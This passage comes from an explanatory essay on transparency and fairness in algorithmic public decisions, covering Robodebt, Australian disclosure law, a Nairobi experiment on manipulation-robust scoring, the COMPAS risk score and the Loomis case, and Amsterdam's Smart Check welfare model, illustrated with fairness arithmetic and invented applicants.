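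Robodebt letters arrived over several years, and each recipient had a different debt and different missing payslips. Many were ashamed to talk about being accused of taking money they weren't entitled to. Welfare recipients also have less political influence than the parents of students applying to university.

It may have mattered just as much that the exam grades were easier to reverse than the welfare debts. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades and could replace five million results without collecting any new information. To end its scheme, the Australian government had to give up the savings it expected, repay hundreds of millions of dollars and admit that it had acted unlawfully.

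Two cases aren't enough to separate all these causes. Still, the students would probably have won fairly quickly even if Ofqual had never published its formula, since they could see that their results were lower than the grades their teachers had given them. A clearer description of averaging would have helped Dana less than the 2014 legal advice, which a lawyer could have used to challenge every averaged debt at once. The description would have let her contest only her own debt, and only if she still had her payslips.

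### A line in the privacy policy

Australia has since passed a law requiring government agencies and most larger businesses to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty applies if a computer program uses someone's personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

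An organisation must disclose what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they help people make. The national privacy regulator, OAIC, explains in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) that the duty covers simple rule-based software as well as AI. It would clearly apply to a program like Robodebt's.

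But the department could probably have complied with a sentence like "We use income information from the tax office to help decide whether you owe us money." That sentence doesn't mention averaging, the share of debts that turn out to be false, or the legal advice. The law doesn't require anyone to notify the people affected, and it gives them no right to request more information or contest a decision. Dana would have had to look up the privacy policy herself, and she would have learned less from it than from newspapers in late 2016.

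Western Australia has a stronger law, in force since July 2026. It requires the organisations it covers to tell people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how the system is used, and let people ask for a human to intervene. Such a law might have helped someone like Dana discover the averaging sooner, although she would still have had to argue her own case.

The regulator has also recommended that federal agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate and the laws that allow it, which is closer to the public registers of algorithms that some cities keep. In October 2025, it checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. Two others seemed to be automating decisions without disclosing it, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the other 17 were automating any. Even if the department had followed this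 recommendation in full, the list might not have exposed Robodebt, because a law that lets a computer make decisions doesn't make every calculation it performs lawful. To expose the problem, the department would have had to publish its legal grounds for treating an average as proof of a debt.

### Would people game a published rule?

The usual objection to publishing a rule, that people will game it, barely applies to Robodebt, because Dana could not change what she had earned years earlier. She could only send in her payslips, which would have made the decision more accurate.

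Ofqual had slightly more reason to fear disclosure, because some schools might have raised their teachers' grades if they had known in May that small classes would mostly keep them. But schools had already submitted everything by late July, and Ofqual said it was withholding the details to stop results leaking early.

The objection is much stronger when a system scores behaviour that people can easily change. Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that analyse how they use their phones, such as how often they call or text, and lend to those who resemble reliable borrowers. If a lender announced that people who make more calls get bigger loans, its customers could make more calls. Secrecy gives the lender only limited protection. In one case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

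In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight describe a field experiment they ran in Nairobi to measure the downside of disclosure. With the Busara Center, a research organisation, they built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead.

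In some weeks people received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them to change one habit, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. This let the researchers estimate how hard each habit was to change. In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them from their phone use as having a high income or some other characteristic.

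The researchers randomly varied whether people could see the rule behind the app's guess. Some knew only what the app was meant to guess and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how different behaviour would change their payment. One formula, quoted in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), paid 200 shillings plus 5 shillings for every 10 calls a person made, with deductions for sending texts.

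They also compared two ways of building the rule. A standard model looks for habits that predict income and assumes that people will keep behaving as before. The alternative, which they call "strategy-robust", expects people to respond. Suppose a person normally makes x₀ calls a week and the rule pays β for each one. If c measures how quickly extra calls become a burden, the person will make

x = x₀ + β/c

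calls. The lower c is, the more their behaviour changes. According to the researchers' estimates, a reward of one US cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 30 more texts a week, while one cent per call would produce only about two more calls. The standard method fits its rule to x₀, but the robust method fits it to x, the behaviour it expects once the rule is in use. It therefore tends to rely less on habits that people can easily fake, even if those habits predict income well when nobody is trying to influence the result.

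Disclosure reduced the standard rules' performance by 23 percent but the robust rules' by only 9.3 percent. Building the rules to withstand manipulation therefore prevented about 59 percent of the loss from disclosure, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent. The results have changed between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports losses of 23 percent for the standard rules and about 8 percent for the robust ones, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports 17 and 6 percent. In every version, the robust rules lost less than half as much performance as the standard ones.

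The implications for a real lender are less clear. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in people's income, so the app's guesses were poor even before anyone tried to influence them. Its users risked nothing by trying, and real borrowers might try harder to get a larger loan. A lender would also have to run experiments like these to find out which habits its customers can fake.

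Some customers would also find it easier than others to change their behaviour. In the Nairobi experiment, people at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as people at the 10th. A lender that published an ordinary rule might therefore give larger loans to people who are good at gaming it than to equally reliable borrowers who are not. A robust rule can reduce this advantage, but the lender has to accept a rule that is less accurate on paper and works better once people know about it.

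## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal courts

COMPAS is a score that predicts whether a defendant in an American court will commit another crime. The company equivant, formerly called Northpointe, sells it to courts and prison services and treats the formula as a trade secret. Kenyan lenders have some reason to hide their formulas, because customers can easily change how they use their phones. That reason applies less to COMPAS, because defendants can't change their age or how often the police have arrested them.

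COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Defendants answer its 137 questions, or staff fill in the answers from criminal records. The questions cover education and employment but not race, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by a non-profit newsroom. The software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. In Broward County, Florida, judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's prison service chose COMPAS in 2012 to help plan treatment and supervision. Judges there also received the scores in the background reports they order before sentencing.

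### What Eric Loomis could not see

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His background report included a COMPAS bar chart that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set out these facts in its decision on his appeal, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

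Loomis could see his scores and the answers to 21 questions about his criminal record, one of which recorded 12 previous arrests. He could not see how much each answer counted or whom the software had compared him with. His expert witness testified that the court didn't even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis believed that COMPAS raised his score because he was a man, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men, and neither side could check.

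Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information about him as an individual. The court unanimously rejected his appeal on 13 July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers on the form and argue that other evidence proved the scores wrong, and that the judge had seen nothing that Loomis had not. It also held that considering sex made the scores more accurate. The court accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, although nobody can test such a statement.

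The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison or to set the conditions of supervision, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may also consider a score when deciding whether a person can be safely supervised in the community, provided that the score isn't decisive and they give independent reasons for the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, since a judge who decides that someone can't be safely supervised in the community has usually decided on prison.

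The court required written warnings, rather than disclosure, in every background report that contains a COMPAS score. The judge learns from them that the company has withheld how it weighs the answers, and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The judge also learns that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. These warnings give a judge good reason to trust the score less, but the judge cannot work out by how much.

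Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

### An audit from public records

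The warning about minority offenders owed much to ProPublica, which had published a test of COMPAS on real defendants seven weeks before the ruling. The court cited that test. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. The reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. At their request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014.

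They took the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records up to April 2016. Removing people they had followed for less than two years left 7,214. They counted anyone with a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as flagged. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding arrests for traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

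| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, flagged (false positive rate) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, not flagged | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, did not reoffend (false discovery rate) | 805 (37%) | 349 (41%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. It had also rated white defendants who did reoffend as low risk much more often than Black defendants who did.

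ProPublica found this using only the scores, later arrests and race of thousands of people, without the formula. It published the results more than three years after the county scored the first people in the data.

ProPublica checked a sample of 400 cases and found that it had matched just under 4 percent to the wrong records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a larger mistake in the data. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off properly only to people who had not reoffended, so its data included too many people who had. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and raises the false discovery rates, but has little effect on the false positive rates that caused the controversy.

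ProPublica's explanation of the gap is less secure. It calculated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the Broward data. The score seemed to fall with age along a curve, although Northpointe's documentation describes a straight line. Once they allowed for the curve, knowing a person's race hardly improved their predictions of the score. They concluded that COMPAS may depend only weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal record. But they lacked most of the questionnaire answers, and only Northpointe can check their reconstruction.

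### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that a score is fair if defendants who receive it are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. COMPAS did reasonably well on that test, since 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to roughly the same risk in both groups.

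ProPublica had compared false positive rates, the company had in effect compared false discovery rates, and both had their figures right. A small example shows why the two rates usually can't both be equal across groups. Suppose a county scores 1,000 people from a northern town, 500 of whom will reoffend, and 1,000 from a southern town, 200 of whom will. In each town, the software flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 40 percent of the people it flags will not.

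| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

In both towns, two people are wrongly flagged for every three correctly flagged. The north has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so a larger share of them is wrongly flagged.

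The county could try to lower the north's false positive rate to 10 percent, which allows 50 wrong flags. If 40 percent of northern flags are still wrong, only 75 can be correct, and the software will miss 85 percent of northern reoffenders but only 40 percent of southern ones. If the software still catches 300 northern reoffenders, only 14 percent of northern flags will be wrong, compared with 40 percent of southern flags. A judge would then have good reason to treat a flagged northerner as a greater risk than a flagged southerner.

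The same steps work for any numbers. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and d the false discovery rate. Correct flags make up p(1 − m) of the group, and each comes with d/(1 − d) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's equation in slightly different notation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × (1 − m)

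If two groups have the same d and m but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly (d is zero) or never catches anyone.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result without reducing scores to a yes or no. It set three conditions for fairness. Each score must mean the same risk in both groups, the average score among reoffenders must be the same in both, and so must the average among non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is close to true. The proof also covers risk estimates that people make, so a judge working from experience faces the same conflict.

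Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the Broward data reoffended, Northpointe could not have equalised every measure at once. But the proof doesn't imply that the gap had to be as wide as it was. If only 10 percent of flags in the two invented towns were wrong, the false positive rates would be about 7 and 2 percent, and the difference would harm far fewer people.

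ProPublica's audit showed who bore which errors, but it did not establish which errors a court should care about most. That depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If they stay in jail, a false positive deprives someone of their freedom. If they get help finding work, the people wrongly scored as low risk may be worse off. Chouldechova treats fairness as an ethical question that cannot be resolved with statistics.

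The reoffending rates are also disputable, because they count arrests and many offenders are never caught. In 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, part of the measured difference in reoffending comes from policing. Black and white defendants with the same score would then not pose the same risk, but it's impossible to tell from the Broward data whether police do catch Black offenders more often.

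### Two facts against 137 questions

A secret formula might be worth having if it predicted much better than a public one. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used ProPublica's data to compare COMPAS with a simpler formula in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, while a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time. They also paid people online to read short descriptions of defendants and guess who would reoffend. The pooled guesses were right 67 percent of the time, and the mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants even though the descriptions left out race.

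Abrahamson's opinion in the Loomis case had already cited a 2014 study in which four facts did as well as COMPAS: sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and several colleagues developed a method that searches for the best short list of rules. On the Broward data, it produced a list that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that the rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. If Wisconsin had used this list, Loomis could have seen that it counts being a man against someone only between the ages of 18 and 20.

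Other readable models give a probability instead of a yes or no. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) presents one for Broward that gives a defendant one point for being 31 or younger, one for at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the past three years.

| Points | Predicted chance of a new conviction for a crime charged within two years |
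|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 73% |

Joel, an invented defendant, is 28 and has five earlier misdemeanour charges, one of them from last year, so he gets all three points. If two of the older charges belong to another man with the same name, he can prove that his record is wrong and that correcting it lowers his risk from 73 to 50 percent.

### Mistakes on the form

A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after staff had miscalculated his COMPAS score, and he noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards. According to Rudin and colleagues, he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't prove that the mistake had affected his score. This undermines the Wisconsin court's argument that Loomis was protected because he could check his answers.

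Such mistakes are probably common. If staff get 1 percent of answers wrong at random, about three-quarters of forms with 137 questions will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 percent of three-question forms like Joel's. Not every error changes a score, but only the company can tell which ones do, because the formula is secret.

Rudin and colleagues also found people in the Broward data who had long or serious criminal records but the lowest possible risk score, including a man with a history of cocaine trafficking and violence. They suspect mistakes in the data but can't confirm this. A defendant has no reason to report an error in his favour, so if the formula is secret, errors like these may never be found.

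A simple, public score doesn't prevent mistakes either. In California, someone entered too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues from cases like these that courts, hospitals and others making serious decisions should use models that people can read. The usual alternative is to keep a complicated model and fit a simpler one to explain it, as some lenders do. Rudin objects that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the original, because if the two always matched, the court could use the simpler one in its place. If they match 90 percent of the time, one defendant in ten gets a misleading explanation, and defendants cannot tell whether theirs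 is misleading.

Rudin argues that readable models are not usually less accurate than opaque ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as ages and arrests. Readable models also let a judge see what the score leaves out. COMPAS's risk scores ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. One Broward defendant charged with kidnapping got the lowest score because he had no prior record.

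A later review that Rudin co-wrote, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), restates the policy that nobody should use an unreadable model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. Rudin and her colleagues expect few unreadable models to meet this standard. Companies would find it hard to charge for three rules that fit on an index card, but the researchers reply that academics will build such models for free.

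COMPAS may not be very complicated. Its documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and a few other scores. If that is roughly true, the main obstacle to understanding it is secrecy, which the company could remove by publishing the weights.

Matching COMPAS is also a weak test of simple models. Every method tested on the Broward data is wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the available facts are of limited use in predicting who will be arrested again. Simple models may do worse than complex ones when the data contain more predictive information, as with medical images, and Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define for images.

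Wang and colleagues' results support Rudin, with some qualifications. They compared models by how often each ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The best readable models came within two percentage points of the best unreadable ones at predicting crime over two years, both in Broward and in about 250,000 records from Kentucky. But the best readable models were larger than Joel's three-line table, which makes them harder to check by hand. Models also lost accuracy when used in a different place. Readable models built in Broward did 5 to 12 points worse at predicting general reoffending in Kentucky than readable models built in Kentucky. A court therefore needs to test another state's scorecard before using it, even if the scorecard is easy to read.

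A model that people can read can still be unfair. The rule lists had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants, as COMPAS did. Rudin and colleagues found that even a score based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger. Anyone can understand the rule "younger people are riskier", but finding the racial gap requires counting the errors by group. This is a good reason to audit simple models too, as Amsterdam later did with one used in a welfare check. Economists have also compared requiring simple models with auditing complex ones.

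Rudin and colleagues answer that people can at least argue about a public model's fairness based on what it does. The long dispute over how COMPAS uses age and race is good evidence for this, because publishing the formula would have settled it quickly.

### What changed afterwards

The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Neither that ruling nor ProPublica's audit required the company to publish its formula. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the decision as allowing the state to keep using COMPAS.

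Courts elsewhere adopted scores that anyone can calculate. By 2020, according to Wang and colleagues, New Jersey, Arizona, Kentucky and several large cities were using the Public Safety Assessment, which has published factors and points. The federal prison system has also published the points behind PATTERN, the score it introduced after a 2018 prison reform law. Publication did not guarantee equal treatment. In Kentucky, judges in different counties applied the Public Safety Assessment differently, and the statewide gap between white and Black defendants' release rates seems to have grown, although release rates rose similarly for both groups within the same county.

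In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had supported risk scores, came to oppose them altogether, and California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

Idaho went furthest on disclosure. A 2019 law opens the data and records behind pretrial risk scores to public inspection and testing, lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated, and stops companies from withholding this information as a trade secret. The law provides most of what Loomis had asked for, but it covers only decisions before trial, so it would not have helped him at sentencing.

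## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair and open welfare check

Amsterdam opened its Smart Check welfare model in 2023 because journalists asked, whereas Idaho had to pass a law to open its pretrial scores to outsiders. The city had built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that its investigators should examine. The model is one of the fairest tests of transparency by design because the city had chosen a type of model that people can read, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients and described it in a public register.

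### Why Dutch cities were under pressure

Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed some families into poverty and led the government to resign in 2021, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Pulitzer Center. The authorities had used a machine-learning model to help choose which parents to check, though it remains unclear how much the model contributed to the scandal.

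Another system, SyRI, combined government records to look for people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. Officials used it only in certain neighbourhoods, often ones where many residents had a migration background (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*). On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against it, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked.

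Rotterdam had its own score for people already on welfare. Between 2017 and 2021, the city calculated it from 315 facts about each recipient, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years on records requests and negotiations to get the model. Rotterdam refused to release the model's training data, but had accidentally left it in the code behind some charts it sent.

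The reporters could then change one fact at a time. For example, they set everyone's gender in the data to male, then to female, and compared the scores. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch. According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than picking people at random. The reporters still couldn't tell whether it wrongly flagged women more often than men, because Rotterdam would not release investigation results for each group.

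Rotterdam suspended its score in mid-2021, well before the March 2023 story by the journalists who are often credited with ending it. The city's audit office had warned earlier in 2021 that a variable such as fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. Members of the lower house of parliament also asked why a project that had selected people for checks for four years was still a "pilot" (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

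### A score made of fifteen parts

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted software to make the first selection of applications to investigate, so that fewer people would face an investigation and a larger share of investigations would find a real problem.

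Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which, like Rotterdam's model, combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the others. Each of Rotterdam's trees could apply up to nine tests to different facts, so the effect of one fact depended on the rest. In an explainable boosting machine, each tree normally uses a single feature, so engineers can add up all the trees about assets, for example, and draw one graph of how much each level of assets raises or lowers the score. Some versions also include selected pairs of features, which can be inspected in the same way.

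To score an applicant, the software adds a starting value, b, to the contributions of the features and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Smart Check flagged anyone with a risk above 0.56, which on this formula means a total above about 0.24.

Noor, an invented applicant, starts at 0.05. Her previous benefits add 0.30, her registered addresses add 0.25, her assets subtract 0.20 and the other 12 features together subtract 0.05. Her total is 0.35, which gives a risk of 0.59, so the software flags her. If one of the addresses is a clerical error and the correct number of addresses adds only 0.05, her risk falls to 0.54 and she is not flagged. Anyone with this breakdown can see how the error affected the result, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS score. But Noor could not detect bias from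 the breakdown, just as Ruth could not detect it from her letter.

### Approval from experts, refusal from recipients

The city assessed Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights before the pilot. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

*AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, found weaknesses in this paperwork. The city's legal basis was a general duty to investigate whether people qualify for welfare, but the city admitted that the law described this duty only in outline. According to the documents, applicants also filled in 95 percent of forms unclearly or incompletely. Bagchi asks why the city didn't fix that problem first, since it might then not have needed a model.

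The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021, explaining the data, the variables and the bias tests. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city would process too much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and that the public had too little control over such systems. The council said about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

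The council understood the system well enough to criticise it in detail. In response, the city removed age and some other variables from the model, but the council could not stop it from going ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Better safeguards might not have persuaded them. Research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

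Elected politicians had less chance to object. Members of the city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, about a year and a half after the welfare recipients had.

### Who was wrongly flagged

The city tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

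Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this model. The rates are consistent with one another, and readers can use them to calculate the number of people in each category.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
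| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need investigating | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

A non-Dutch applicant was about 29 percent more likely than a Dutch one to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who did not need investigating, non-Dutch people were 70 percent more likely to be flagged. But the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant than when it flagged a non-Dutch one. These measures conflict for the same reason they did with COMPAS.

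Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But that share depends partly on how many people in each group did nothing wrong. If the city had met its standard exactly by reducing the non-Dutch share from 17.68 to 13.70 percent, and changed nothing else, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants.

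Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues that such measures cannot settle whether a difference in treatment is justified. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, they also don't show how that difference affects people. Amsterdam's audit office had reached a related conclusion in 2023, when it urged the city's political leaders to decide for themselves what counted as fair. The leaders agreed to do so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), after the Smart Check pilot had ended.

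The test also depended on investigators' judgement. The city admitted that its label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had found fault more readily with migrants' applications, the model would have learned to do the same, and the test would have counted some of its wrong flags as correct.

Amsterdam also tested its staff for bias, which deployers rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, roughly the opposite of the model's bias.

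### Changing the weights

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contains 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. A model trained on this data can predict better by using any feature that is more common among non-Western applicants.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
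|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

With these weights, both groups appear to need investigating equally often, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful for the model's predictions. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this invented example.

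In the city's test, the new model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. It also seemed 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the first model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and Lighthouse Reports later found that reweighting had widened this gap, which the city had not checked for.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. Equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, and equal results for migrant women could hide unfair treatment of those in certain postcodes. The smallest of these groups contain too few people for a reliable test.

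### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city says the pilot began in April and Lighthouse Reports says June, but both say it ended in August.

The bias reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had built Smart Check to reduce investigations, but they increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed checking.

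Part of the rise probably came from the threshold. Over half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in their ordinary work. If only 70 of every 1,000 applicants needed investigating, and the error rates for Dutch applicants in the first test stayed the same, the model would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag about 240. The pilot used a different model and may not have been this bad, but a threshold that seems reasonable on past investigations can produce far too many flags among ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold.

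The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 percent gap would mean it had wrongly flagged 98 of the women. With groups of that size, a gap at least as large would appear about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of 1,600 applications was too small to show whether the gap was due to chance.

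That may be why the city describes the results differently. On openresearch.amsterdam, it calls the bias analysis inconclusive and says the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. Lighthouse Reports published its data, but the city's summary contains no figures. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their selection during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications.

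De Koning and others wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. He told the city council of his decision in late November 2023, and the council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the pilot ended in autumn 2024, but this looks like a mistake, since it also says the end came less than a year after the reporting began in early 2023. The organisation's detailed account gives November 2023.

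The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept because he saw returning to the old process as also a choice to keep its bias. The city had promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

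Still, the city discovered the problem within months by counting wrong flags in each group, and it stopped before using the model on many more people. Nobody had found the bias by reading the model, although it was the readable kind that Rudin recommends. The welfare recipients had foreseen discrimination without reading the model or counting its errors, but their warning could not show which groups the model would treat worse.

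### Testing data that nobody could take away

Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents in January 2023, expecting the resistance it had met elsewhere. Amsterdam handed them over immediately, along with several versions of the model. The reporters could use these to see how the model scored invented applicants, but they couldn't find out how often it had been wrong about real people, because European privacy law prevented the city from releasing real applicants' records.

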